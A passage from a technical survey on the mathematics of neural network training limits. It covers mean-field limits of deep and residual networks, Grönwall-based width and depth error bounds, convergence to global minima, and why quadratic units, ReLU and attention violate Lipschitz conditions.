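A weight between two hidden layers belongs to a pair of units, so a single distribution of units cannot describe the limit. Nguyen and Pham instead give each unit a random label from a fixed probability space, with one space for each layer. In the limit, a weight is a function of time and the labels of the two units it connects. Training changes these functions but not the labels. To construct a finite network, they draw m labels per layer and set the initial weights to the values of the limit's functions at those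 labels. The proof can then bound the distance between each weight in the finite network and its counterpart in the limit.

For ordinary units, the conditions require that σ be bounded and Lipschitz, and that σ′ be Lipschitz. The slope of the loss with respect to the output must also be bounded and Lipschitz, which excludes squared error but admits the logistic loss and the Huber loss. (Nguyen and Pham note that σ may grow if one adds other assumptions.)

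A weight's speed is at most the output of the unit below it times the sensitivity of the loss to the unit above it. Because σ is bounded, only the sensitivity can make the speed large. The sensitivity contains the weights of all the layers above, with one factor σ′ per layer. The output weights have no weights above them, so they grow at most like t. The weights one layer down have a speed of at most order t, so they grow at most like t². One layer further down, the speed is at most of order t·t² = t³ and the weights grow at most like t⁴, so the power doubles with each layer.

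### A fixed-point argument for the limit

The comparison makes sense only if the limit equations have exactly one solution. To prove this, Nguyen and Pham define a map F on trajectories. Given any candidate trajectory, F computes the velocities the weights would have along it and integrates them over time to produce a new trajectory. A solution is a trajectory that F leaves unchanged.

If the velocities had a single Lipschitz constant c, applying F to two candidates would give a gap at time t of at most

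c·∫ gap(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

After j applications of F, the gap is at most (cT)^j/j! times its original size. This bound eventually shrinks toward zero because j! grows faster than (cT)^j. For cT = 10, the bound is about 2,800 after 10 applications and 0.004 after 30. Repeated applications therefore converge to a solution, and two different solutions cannot exist, since F would leave the gap between them unchanged.

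The Lipschitz conditions on σ and σ′ control the layer outputs and sensitivities as they do on a bounded weight set. Here c is of order S^(2L+2), where S bounds the size of the weights and grows with T at the rates just derived.

Normally distributed starting weights are unbounded, so no single c works for all of them. Nguyen and Pham therefore split the weights at a cutoff R. For weights below R, c grows only linearly with R. Weights above R are so rare that they contribute a term of order e^(−R²), up to constants in the exponent. Choosing R = √j gives a factor of about (cT√j)^j/j!, which still tends to zero because j! grows like (j/e)^j.

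### The width bound and its constant

Suppose first that the starting weights after the first layer never exceed R. Let m be the smallest width of any hidden layer. Nguyen and Pham prove that the root-mean-square distance between the finite network's weights and their counterparts up to time T is, with high probability, at most of order

(1/√m + √η)·exp(c₀^p·(1 + T^p)·(1 + R)), with p ≤ c₀^L,

up to logarithms. The constant c₀ depends on neither depth nor time. The largest width enters only through a logarithm, so the layers need not have similar sizes.

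The dependence on width is the same as for one hidden layer, but the constant is far larger. If c₀ were 2, the exponent at T = 1 and R = 1 could reach 1,024 for three weight matrices and about 262,000 for four. The result holds "with high probability", but the bound on the failure probability includes a term of order L·m·exp(−m^(1/52)). With all constants set to 1 and equal widths, that term drops below 1 only when m exceeds 10¹²⁸. It comes from the high moments the proof uses to control the weights and has little bearing on real networks.

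If the initial weights are unbounded, the proof needs another cutoff, this time at a multiple of √(log m). The exponential then grows more slowly than any power of m, so the error still shrinks like a power of the width. Nguyen and Pham do not compute the exponent, which is smaller than 1/2. It does not depend on depth or training time, but how wide the network must be for the bound to hold depends on both.

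### Three layers in numbers

A direct calculation for a network with three weight matrices shows how the compounding arises. Let

yⱼ = wⱼ·x, z_k = average over j of uⱼ_k·σ(yⱼ), f(x) = average over k of a_k·σ(z_k).

The activation is tanh, inputs have length at most 1, and the loss has a slope of size at most 1 with Lipschitz constant 1. The weights a and u start between −1 and 1. The speed of a never exceeds 1, so the size of a at training time t is at most 1 + t. The speed of u is at most the size of a, so the size of u is at most 1 + t + t²/2.

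If the matched weights of two such networks differ by at most Δ, their weighted sums z differ by at most (1 + u)Δ, where u now denotes the bound on |u|. Their predictions then differ by at most (1 + a(1 + u))Δ. This difference changes the slope of the loss, and backpropagation multiplies that change by a and u again on the way to the first layer. For large weights, the main term in the velocity difference is therefore (au)²Δ. The table also includes the smaller terms.

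| Training time | Bound on output weights | Bound on middle weights | Largest growth rate of the gap | Grönwall factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 62 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 374 | 7 × 10⁸⁸ |

If the sampling error is 1/√m, the width m must be about 4 × 10²⁴ to keep the bound on the gap below 0.1 up to time 1.

For long training, (au)² grows like t⁶, and integrating it gives an exponent of order T⁷. With one hidden layer, the same calculation gives a² ≈ t² and an exponent of order T³, as Mei and colleagues obtained. For L weight matrices the exponent is of order T^(2^L − 1), so ten matrices give an exponent of order T¹⁰²³.

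The doubling of powers is probably an artefact of the proof. The argument that a typical unit moves at most a distance of order √T under gradient flow also holds for every layer of a deep network, but the bound for the first of three layers is of order T⁴. The argument does not apply in Nguyen and Pham's framework, which also covers update rules that do not follow the gradient of any loss. The argument alone would not repair the theorem either, because a few very large weights could still amplify a gap.

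### Middle layers that collapse

Each unit in the second hidden layer averages over very many independent starting weights, so by the law of large numbers all units of that layer receive nearly the same input, apart from their biases. Nguyen and Pham prove that independent starting weights greatly simplify the infinite-width limit of networks with at least four layers. If the starting biases are also constant, then in common architectures all the weights in an intermediate layer shift by the same amount during training, so a single number describes the whole layer's change at any time.

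A finite network that stays close to this limit has the same defect, so an accurate approximation is not always desirable. Nguyen and Pham avoid the collapse by starting with correlated weights. Another solution is for each layer to add only a small correction to its input.

### Depth as a substitute for width

Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, considers residual networks with L layers of m units and the rule

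hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + (1/(Lm))·Σⱼ φ(hᵢ₋₁, θᵢⱼ).

Here φ is the output of one unit, a vector with as many entries as h, and θᵢⱼ contains that unit's weights. The standard choice is φ = v·σ(u·h/d), where d is the number of entries of h and the vectors u and v are the unit's input and output weights. All units start with independent random weights. As L grows, the layer outputs approach a curve h(s) that solves

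dh/ds = E[φ(h, θ(s))], for s from 0 to 1,

where E is the average over the distribution of weights at position s.

The network computes this curve approximately, and each layer makes two errors. Replacing the curve by a straight step of length 1/L causes an error of order 1/L², and over L layers these errors add up to order 1/L. Replacing the average E by an average over m units causes a random error of order 1/(L√m) with mean zero. Random errors in different layers are independent at the start of training, so they partly cancel, and over L layers they add up to only √L/(L√m), which is 1/√(Lm). Chizat proves that after a fixed amount of training the total error is still at most of order

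1/L + 1/√(Lm),

with high probability, provided this quantity is small enough.

The sampling error depends only on the total number of units, so a deep network approaches the infinite-width limit even if every layer is narrow. With 100 layers of 100 units, both terms are 0.01. With 10,000 layers of one unit, the sampling term is still 0.01 and the other term is 0.0001. A 2022 bound by Ding and colleagues contained 1/√m and required wide layers.

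Chizat compares this with stochastic gradient descent, where 1/L corresponds to the step size and m to the batch size. For a fixed total number of units, wider layers do not reduce the sampling error, but the computer can process their units in parallel.

### Grönwall's inequality along depth and along training

The argument above covers random starting weights. During training, the weights also drift from their counterparts, and they become dependent because every unit influences all the others. Chizat controls this by applying Grönwall's inequality twice.

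Let E_Z be the largest distance between a unit's weights and their counterparts at the current training step, and let C be the Lipschitz constant of φ. Write ε for 1/L + 1/√(Lm). Within one forward pass, the gap e between the layer output and the limit curve satisfies roughly

eᵢ ≤ (1 + C/L)·eᵢ₋₁ + (C/L)·E_Z + (new errors).

The product of the factors over all layers is at most e^C, and the gap is at most of order e^C·(C·E_Z + ε). The backward pass follows a similar recursion, but its error also includes the effect of the forward gap, so its bound has a factor of about e^(2C) instead of e^C.

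One training step then changes the weight gap by the step size times these gaps:

E_Z(k+1) ≤ (1 + ηA)·E_Z(k) + ηAε,

where A contains the factor e^(2C) but not L or m. Summing over the steps gives E_Z ≤ (e^(AT) − 1)·ε. The exponential along depth still sits inside the exponential along training, but the total length of the depth variable is 1 however many layers the network has.

If C = 1, e^(2C) is about 7.4. If A were equal to e^(2C), the Grönwall factor at T = 1 would be about 1,600 at any depth. In a plain network whose layers each multiply a disturbance by e, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient contains a factor of about e^(2L−2). For ten layers, that is about 66 million, and it appears in the exponent of the Grönwall factor.

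The straight-step error is small only if the average E[φ(h, θ(s))] changes smoothly along depth, even though neighbouring layers start with independent weights. Chizat proves that two units of the limit that start with the same weights at positions s and s′ differ after training by at most (e^(cT) − 1)·|s − s′|, for some constant c, so the weight distributions of nearby layers stay similar. This step also uses Lipschitz derivatives of φ, because the velocity of the weights contains the derivative of φ.

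### The standard unit needs clipping

The theorem assumes that φ and its derivatives are Lipschitz in the weights and the layer output together. The standard unit v·σ(u·h/d) violates this even for tanh, because its slope with respect to h is proportional to the product of u and v. Chizat treats this unit separately, requiring σ′ and σ″ to be bounded but allowing σ itself to be unbounded.

Gradient clipping takes over part of the work that a bounded σ does in plain networks. The update of u contains the inner product of v with the backward signal, which has no upper limit for random weights. A difference between two networks would pick up such a factor at every training step, and each multiplication leaves fewer finite moments to control. Limiting the inner product to a fixed interval prevents this. With clipping in the update and in the backward pass, the error is at most of order

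1/L + √(d/(Lm)),

up to logarithms. The hidden width m must be at least proportional to d, which Chizat suspects is unnecessary. If the backward pass is not clipped, the theorem requires m to be at least proportional to d².

Multiplying every correction by a large factor α brings back the near-initialization regime inside each layer, as it does for a whole network with one hidden layer. For the limit in which φ is linear in the movement of the weights, Chizat proves an error bound of order 1/α + 1/L + α/√(Lm), assuming that one more derivative of φ is Lipschitz. The bound is smallest when α is about (Lm)^(1/4). For Lm = 10⁸ it is then about 0.02, whereas the sampling term α/√(Lm) is 10⁻⁴ when α = 1.

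### Measured errors of residual networks

Chizat tested the rates on tanh networks of depth L and width m, using ten random inputs of ten entries each and random targets. After 100 steps of gradient descent, when the loss was close to zero, the distance between their outputs and those of a reference network with depth and width 1,000 matched 0.15/L + 0.22/√(Lm), with both coefficients fitted to the data. The formula matched even at width 1.

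A larger test covered 2,100 trained networks, with L and m up to 200 and d up to 100. The errors followed the predicted form when d/(Lm) was moderate, but when it was large, some were far larger than predicted. Chizat attributes this to errors compounding exponentially from layer to layer once they are no longer small. Bounds on the average error are therefore probably impossible, because a very rare explosion in the error can dominate the average.

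These experiments support the powers of L, m and d, but they do not test the factor e^(AT), because Chizat fitted new coefficients for each number of training steps.

### Letting the layer vector grow too

The bound √(d/(Lm)) gets worse as d grows, so one might conclude that long layer vectors are harmful. But a long vector has a limit of its own, in which its entries behave like independent samples of one random variable. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, prove that the trained network approaches this limit with an error of at most order

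1/L + √(d/(Lm)) + 1/√d.

The analysis assumes that the first five derivatives of σ are bounded, as they are for softplus and the identity. The activation must grow at most linearly, for the same reason as in neural ODEs.

The constant in front grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and the number of examples. Chaintron and colleagues believe that a more careful proof could reduce the dependence on the number of examples, which is only logarithmic in Chizat's bound. The residual structure thus removes the growth with depth but does not slow the growth with training time.

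The bound also suggests how to divide a fixed number of weights P, which is proportional to L·m·d, between the vector length d and the number of units L·m. Increasing d reduces the 1/√d term but leaves fewer units, which increases the sampling term. The two terms balance when d is proportional to P^(1/3), and the error is then of order P^(−1/6). For a billion weights, P^(−1/6) is about 0.03, and halving the error would take 64 times as many weights.

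In experiments with 50 layers of tanh units and 15 training steps, the error of the last layer's output followed this rate. The reference network, with m = d = 2,000, had an error of about 0.1, so the experiments could not measure smaller errors. The error of the network's final output was smaller than the theorem predicts. Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that its middle term is d/(Lm), without the square root, because random fluctuations cancel when the output averages over the d entries. The smallest error would then be of order P^(−1/5), with m and d proportional to the square of the depth. In large language models, width also grows faster than depth.

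### Corrections of size 1/√L

With corrections of size 1/L, random starting weights have almost no effect on the first forward pass, since L independent changes of size 1/L add up to only 1/√L. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, study the larger scaling

hᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + (1/√(Lm))·Wᵢσ(hᵢ₋₁),

where h has m entries and all weights start as standard normal random numbers. The changes now add up to order 1, and each entry of h follows a random walk along depth. In the limit the walk becomes a stochastic differential equation, that is, a differential equation driven by continuous random noise.

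The backward signal g follows another random walk, from the output to the input, whose steps contain σ′(h). If q is the average of g², then q changes along the way at the rate

dq/ds = E[σ′(h)²]·q.

If |σ′| ≤ C, q grows by a factor of at most e^(C²) over the whole network. For tanh, C = 1, so this factor is less than 2.8 at any depth.

The existence proof uses the standard theorem for stochastic differential equations, which guarantees a unique solution if the size of the noise is Lipschitz in the current state and grows at most linearly. A Lipschitz σ meets these conditions for h. The noise in g has size σ′(h)·√q, so σ′ must be bounded and Lipschitz. These conditions on σ and σ′ also give the convergence rate, because they limit how much each layer can amplify errors from earlier layers. Yao and colleagues prove that, at random initialization, the squared distance between a typical entry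 and its limit is at most of order 1/m + 1/L. Finite depth therefore adds an error of order at most 1/√L to the distance itself, rather than 1/L, because straight steps approximate a random path less accurately than they approximate a smooth curve.

Backpropagation uses the same matrix Wᵢ as the forward pass, so after one training step h and g have a correlation that was absent at the start and does not vanish with increasing width. Yao and colleagues calculate that this correlation contributes a term of order 1/L² per layer, compared with 1/L for the effect of the training step itself. Over L layers the correlation adds up to order 1/L, which vanishes as L goes to infinity.

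For a fixed number of training steps, Yao and colleagues' theorem gives a squared error of order 1/L after the width has gone to infinity. The theorem assumes that the limiting equations for training have a solution. The bounds on σ and σ′ do not directly guarantee one, because the equations contain products such as σ(h)·σ′(h̃), where h and h̃ belong to different training steps. If σ is unbounded, the slope of this product with respect to h̃ is unbounded too. The theorem also assumes that the features at different training steps never become linearly dependent. Yao and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 using networks with four hidden layers and widths from 512 to 4,096. The smallest eigenvalues stayed positive, though they came close to zero at width 512.

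Another experiment trained networks of width 128 with an independent copy of the initial weights in the backward pass. As depth increased, the loss curves of residual networks with the 1/√L scaling soon became almost the same as with ordinary backpropagation, but those of plain networks did not.

These squared-error results take the limits in a fixed order. Zhang and Hayou (2026) remove that restriction for σ(z) = z in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*. With clipped gradient descent, the root-mean-square error of the output is at most of order 1/√m + 1/√L for any fixed number of steps, so the width m and depth L may grow in any order or together.

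Without clipping, their result holds only in a weaker sense: the output approaches the same limit with a probability that tends to 1. But after one training step, the average of its square tends to infinity as depth grows, at every fixed width. Rare draws of the initial weights produce an enormous first step, and the output in those runs grows faster than their probability shrinks. The identity activation has Lipschitz constant 1 and a constant derivative, so σ does not cause this failure. The failure fits Chizat's view that only high-probability bounds are possible without stronger clipping.

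### Global minima need independent features

A network can follow its limit closely and still end at a poor solution, because the limit may end there too. For plain networks, Nguyen and Pham prove that the limit reaches a global minimum if training converges in a suitable sense. Their result covers two and three layers with independent starting weights, but for more layers they need the correlated starting weights that prevent the middle layers from collapsing.

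The argument requires that weighted sums of the functions σ(w·x) can approximate any function of the input. If training has stopped, the slope of the loss must average to zero against each of these functions, so it must be zero for every input. The proof shows that the first layer keeps enough variety among its units at every finite time. The proof does not require a convex loss.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization, in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. The hidden weights start with variance 1/m, so each unit receives a random sum of order 1 instead of an average that is the same for all units. The step sizes are large enough for training to change the features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer, by order 1.

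Chen and colleagues prove that the features of different training inputs stay linearly independent throughout training in the infinite-width limit. The last layer's update is a sum over the examples,

−η·Σᵢ χᵢ·(features of xᵢ),

where χᵢ is the slope of the loss for example i. If training converges, this sum is zero. Since the features are independent, every χᵢ must be zero, and with squared error the network then fits every example exactly.

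The conditions on σ come in two kinds. One is familiar: σ must be twice continuously differentiable, with bounded σ′ and σ″. The other concerns independence. No combination

a₁σ(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₙσ(bₙx + cₙ)

may be constant in x if the sizes |bᵢ| are all different and at least one product aᵢbᵢ is nonzero. A similar condition excludes constant products of σ and σ′ after shifts, and σ and σ′ may take each value at only countably many points.

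The identity σ(z) = z satisfies every Lipschitz condition in this section, but it fails the test of independence because σ(2x) − 2σ(x) is zero for all x. In a network with this activation and no biases, the features of the input 2 are twice those of the input 1. If the slopes χ are 2 for the input 1 and −1 for the input 2, their contributions cancel and the last layer stops changing, although both predictions are wrong.

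Tanh passes the test because of where it becomes infinite when extended to complex numbers, not because of its slope. The nearest points to the real line where tanh(bx + c) becomes infinite are at distance π/(2|b|). In a linear combination, the term with the largest |b| therefore has the closest such points, and no other term is infinite there to cancel it. The sigmoid passes too because it is a shifted and rescaled tanh. SiLU also passes, although it is unbounded. ReLU fails because σ(2x) = 2σ(x), but this shows only that the theorem does not cover it.

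In addition, no two training inputs may be orthogonal, and no input may have inner products of equal absolute value with two others. Data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy both conditions with probability 1.

Chen and colleagues measured how much features changed during training and whether they remained independent in three-layer networks on CIFAR-10. With the standard scaling and the near-initialization scaling, the features hardly changed. With averages in every layer, the features changed, but the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix collapsed as the width grew. Only the maximal update parametrization gave features that changed and remained independent.

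The theorem gives neither a rate nor a width at which a finite network would behave this way. Like the results for one hidden layer, it also assumes that training converges instead of proving it.

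## What happens when a condition fails: quadratic units, ReLU and attention

Many of the theorems so far assume that training converges, or at least stays in a region where their constants hold. If σ violates one of the conditions, either assumption can fail. With a quadratic unit, which has no Lipschitz constant, a single step can be far too long. With ReLU, which is Lipschitz but not smooth, two almost identical runs can move apart and stay apart. Attention, the central operation of today's language models, multiplies its inputs together and behaves much like a quadratic unit when they are large.

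### A quadratic unit and the length of a step

Take one unit with σ(z) = z², input 1 and weight w, so that f = w². If the target is 0 and the loss is f²/2 = w⁴/2, the gradient is 2w³, and a step of gradient descent replaces w with

w(1 − 2ηw²).

The new weight is smaller in magnitude than the old one only if ηw² < 1, so training diverges from any start with |w| > 1/√η. For η = 0.01 the limit is 10. From w = 9 the weight goes to −5.58, −2.11 and −1.92, then slowly approaches zero. From w = 11 it goes to −15.6, 60.6, −4,390 and 1.7 billion. When w is large, each new weight is roughly proportional to the cube of the previous one.

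With a Lipschitz activation and one trained layer, the gradient grows at most in proportion to the weights, so a step can multiply a large weight only by a bounded factor. This bound can fail when more than one layer is trained. The linear network with output w₁w₂ diverged in the same way as the quadratic unit because its output is also w² when the two weights are equal.

Stacking quadratic units is much worse. A network of ten layers with one quadratic unit each, input 1 and every weight equal to 1.5 outputs 1.5²⁰⁴⁶, or about 10³⁶⁰, which is too large for a standard 64-bit floating-point number. A ReLU network with the same input and weights outputs 1.5¹⁰, about 58.

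For the single unit, any step size below 1/121 works from w = 11. Clipping also works, since the weight goes from 11 to 3 in eight steps if no step may be longer than 1. The loss satisfies the condition of Zhang and colleagues, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient, because the curvature, 6w², never exceeds 8 plus the size of the gradient, 2|w|³.

### Why gradient flow cannot blow up

Gradient flow avoids the divergence altogether. Let ℒ(t) be the loss at time t. Since dW/dt = −∇ℒ, the chain rule gives

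dℒ/dt = −‖∇ℒ‖² = −‖dW/dt‖².

Integrating from 0 to t shows that the integral of ‖dW/dt‖² equals ℒ(0) − ℒ(t), which is at most ℒ(0) if the loss cannot be negative. The distance from the start is at most the integral of the speed ‖dW/dt‖, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds that integral by √t times the square root of the integral of the squared speed. Hence

‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ √(t·ℒ(0)).

A solution of a differential equation with a continuous right-hand side can end at a finite time only if its norm goes to infinity, and this bound rules that out. The proof requires σ′ to be continuous and the loss to be nonnegative, but it requires no growth condition on σ.

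For the quadratic unit, gradient flow has the solution w(t) = w(0)/√(1 + 4w(0)²t). Starting from 11, it reaches 4.55 at time 0.01. One gradient descent step with η = 0.01 goes from 11 to −15.6. The bound limits the flow's movement over that time to 8.6. The flow moves 6.4, but the gradient descent step moves 26.6. Gradient descent satisfies a similar bound, with 2ℒ(0) in place of ℒ(0), as long as every step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇ℒ‖². The step from 11 raises the loss from about 7,300 to 29,800.

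The argument does not apply to the forward pass of a neural ODE, because the forward pass does not descend any loss. For example, the solution of dh/dt = h² becomes infinite at a finite depth if h starts positive.

The bound limits how far one run travels, but two runs can still drift apart. Controlling the gap between them requires a Lipschitz constant β for the gradient, but only on a ball of radius √(Tℒ(0)) around the start. For the activations that Mu and Klabjan cover, the bound on β has degree 2L − 2 in the weights, so on this ball β is at most of order T^(L−1), and the exponent in Grönwall's inequality is at most of order T^L. For ten weight matrices and a fixed width, this exponent is at most of order T¹⁰, whereas the mean-field calculation that bounded each layer's weights separately gave T¹⁰²³.

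### Saturation as the price of a bound

If tanh replaces the quadratic unit and the target stays at 0, the gradient of the loss tanh²(w)/2 is tanh(w)(1 − tanh²(w)), which never exceeds 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385 in magnitude. With η = 0.01 no step is longer than 0.004, so the weight cannot diverge. But at w = 10 the unit is saturated, meaning that tanh is almost flat there, and the gradient is only about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

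The table compares the two units under gradient flow.

| Starting weight | Gradient, quadratic | Time to reach w = 1, quadratic | Gradient, tanh | Time to reach w = 1, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.19 | 0.068 | 7 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.24 | 0.00018 | 2,760 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 61 million |

At w = 10 the tanh unit has a loss of almost 0.5, the worst possible, yet its gradient is tiny. Training that ends there still satisfies a theorem that guarantees only a small gradient.

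Every bounded activation that never decreases must saturate. If σ stays between −B and B, its total rise is at most 2B, so its slope can exceed s only on intervals with a combined length of at most 2B/s. A bounded function that both rises and falls need not saturate. With σ(z) = sin z, the gradient at w = 10 is about 0.46, and the weight moves quickly to 3π ≈ 9.42, where the output is 0.

The choice of loss can also cancel saturation in the last layer. For a sigmoid output s(w) with target 0, the cross-entropy loss is −ln(1 − s(w)), which equals softplus(w). Its gradient is s(w), which is almost 1 at w = 10. The choice of loss does not cancel saturation in hidden units, though a hidden unit stalls completely only if it is saturated on every training example.

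### Minima that lie at infinity

If the tanh unit has target 1 instead of 0, no finite weight reaches that target. Under gradient flow the loss falls like 1/(16t), while the weight grows like ln(32t)/4. The weight is only 4.3 at t = 10⁶, but it grows without bound and so never converges.

Infinity can also attract weights without saturation. Two tanh units can compute

n·tanh(x + 1/n) − n·tanh(x),

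which approaches the slope of tanh, 1 − tanh²(x), with an error of at most 0.39/n. If that slope is the target on a whole interval of inputs, larger output weights can always lower the loss. No finite weights fit it exactly. Extended to complex numbers, tanh becomes infinite like 1/z near certain points, and its slope becomes infinite like 1/z², which a finite sum of tanh terms cannot reproduce. Boundedness is not the cause here, since two softplus units can approach a sigmoid in the same way.

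Gradient descent need not follow such a path, but a convergence theorem must either allow for it or exclude it. *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) reviews results in which gradient methods diverge, and others in which they converge to saddle points or to local minima that are not global.

### ReLU and the jump in the gradient

The kink in ReLU can break stability even in a model with one weight. Let f = σ(w), where σ is the ReLU, and train w by gradient flow on the loss (f − 1)²/2. If w starts positive, it converges to 1 and the loss goes to zero, but if it starts negative, the gradient is zero and w never moves. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 therefore end about 1 apart, and the gap stays about 1 even if they start closer together on opposite sides of zero.

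For ReLU, the exponential in Grönwall's inequality describes how training runs actually separate near the kink. The smooth function ln(1 + e^(kz))/k approaches ReLU as k grows. Its second derivative reaches k/4 at z = 0, so two nearby runs with z close to zero separate exponentially at a rate of about k/4, which goes to infinity with k.

Another problem is that gradient flow starting at exactly w = 0 has more than one solution. Standard software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so w = 0 for all time is a solution. But w(t) = 1 − e^(−t) also satisfies the equation at every moment except t = 0. So does any curve that stays at zero for a while and then follows the same path, except at the moment it leaves zero.

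Most of this ambiguity disappears when the inputs have a bounded density, because averaging over them smooths the kink, as it did for the truncated ReLU in the mean-field limit. The exception is a unit σ(wx + b) with w close to zero, where a small change in b moves the kink at x = −b/w a long way. In *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows*, Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues (2023) assume such a density for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that gradient flow has a solution from every starting point, unique within a suitable class of solutions.

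Smoothness also served to prove convergence, and Eberle and colleagues replace it with an inequality about the shape of the loss. They assume that the target function and the input density are piecewise polynomial. Finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities then describe the loss, and such functions satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality. In its simplest form it states that near a stationary point with loss ℒ*,

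‖∇ℒ‖ ≥ c·|ℒ − ℒ*|^α for some c > 0 and α < 1.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality is the case α = 1/2 with ℒ* the lowest possible loss. To see what the weaker version gives, differentiate (ℒ − ℒ*)^(1−α) along the flow. The result is at most −(1 − α)c‖∇ℒ‖, and ‖∇ℒ‖ is the speed of the weights. The remaining path therefore has a length of at most

(ℒ − ℒ*)^(1−α)/(c(1 − α)),

and a path of finite length must converge. Since α is below 1, the excess loss also falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t.

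Eberle and colleagues conclude that every trajectory that does not diverge converges to a stationary point, and that its loss converges at that rate. The point need not be a global minimum, and the theorem does not determine which trajectories diverge. The tanh unit with target 1 shows why divergent trajectories must be excluded. Far along its path, the gradient is about 4 times the loss, which corresponds to α = 1, and the path is infinitely long.

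### What software computes at the kink

In practice, programs apply the chain rule with a chosen slope for ReLU at zero, and the result may not be the true gradient. For example, if σ is ReLU, the function σ(w) − σ(−w) equals w, whose slope is 1 everywhere. But if the chosen slope at zero is 0, the chain rule gives 0 at w = 0, so gradient descent that starts there never moves, whatever the target.

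Dereich and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in fully connected networks in which every weight is a separate parameter. They approximate ReLU by a sequence of continuously differentiable activations whose values and slopes eventually agree at each point with those the software uses, and remain bounded on bounded intervals. For any such sequence, the gradients of the smoothed losses converge to the gradient the software computes. This is the ordinary gradient wherever the loss is continuously differentiable in a neighbourhood. The theorem does not cover the example above because the two units in that example share the weight w.

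Other work that Dereich and colleagues review describes the output of automatic differentiation programs as a conservative field, meaning that the chain rule for the loss holds at almost every moment along any reasonable curve. The proof that gradient flow cannot blow up uses only this rule, so the bound √(t·ℒ(0)) still holds despite the kink in ReLU. The kink does remove the control over the distance between two neighbouring runs, but very wide networks restore it by limiting how many units change sign.

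### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A language model represents each token, meaning a word or a piece of one, by a vector. An attention layer replaces every vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence and multiplies the result by a matrix. In the simplest case, with one number per token, the output for token i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ),

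where the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each i. The softmax function produces these weights from the scores a·xᵢ·xⱼ.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation is not Lipschitz by looking at a token with xᵢ = 0. All its scores are zero, so it gives every one of the N tokens the same weight 1/N. The derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ at this point is

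1/N + a·(variance of x₁, …, x_N),

and the variance has no upper limit. With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, 10 and −10, the derivative is 67, and moving the zero to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8. With 100 and −100, a move of only 0.01 shifts the output by 57.5. The general proof covers vectors and several attention heads (parallel copies of the operation with their own weights), and adding biases does not repair the problem.

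Attention fails the Lipschitz condition because of the product xᵢ·xⱼ, which grows quadratically when both inputs grow, as the output of the quadratic unit does. The softmax itself is Lipschitz. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports that its constant is exactly 1/2, and that measurements on the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3 reached 0.4999 and 0.4995.

Attention is Lipschitz if its inputs are bounded. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré) shows that on any bounded set the Lipschitz constant is at most of order √N. The factor multiplying √N depends on the set and can grow exponentially with its radius. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that bounded inputs are no real restriction, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. This argument works for one fixed network. During training, however, the input to a late layer depends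 on the weights of all the earlier ones, so a proof has to bound the weights before it can bound the inputs.

### Attention by distance and other repairs

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a distance. In their L2 attention, Pᵢⱼ is proportional to

exp(−‖W_Q xᵢ − W_K xⱼ‖²/√D),

where D is the number of entries per head, and the matrices W_Q and W_K must be equal. A distant token now gets a tiny weight, so it adds little to the variance. In a version with one number per token and scores −(xᵢ − xⱼ)², the tokens 0, r and −r have a weighted variance of at most 0.47, however large r is.

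The resulting constant still grows with the sequence length N, roughly as √N·log N. For one head with 64 entries per token, 1,000 tokens and matrices of norm 1, the bound of Kim and colleagues is about 74 for a single layer. *LipShiFT* (2025) cites this dependence on input size as a reason to replace attention with an operation that shifts parts of the vectors between positions.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) instead builds attention layers from gradient flows on convex functions. Each layer takes a short gradient step on its input. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, for the same reason that a convex loss kept two training runs from moving apart.

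Another approach leaves attention unchanged and bounds its sensitivity near a given input. Havens, Araujo and colleagues use it in *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* to obtain useful guarantees for image models. These local bounds suit a trained model, but a stability proof for training would need them along the whole trajectory.

These repairs have reduced the accuracy of image classifiers. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing a low Lipschitz constant on a transformer results in very low accuracy on ordinary images and a very low share of images with a guaranteed correct answer. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), Lipschitz transformers did no better than Lipschitz residual networks on small colour images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) still finds no transformer with guarantees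 against input changes as large as those that convolutional networks tolerate. *LipNeXt* (2026), meanwhile, scaled Lipschitz-bounded image models to a billion parameters.

### Attention in an infinitely deep transformer

In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026), Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues keep the dot product and recover the needed control by measuring changes differently. They extend the mean-field limit of residual networks to transformers with infinitely many layers and heads. Each head has a matrix Q and a vector q that set the attention scores, and a matrix V that multiplies the resulting weighted average.

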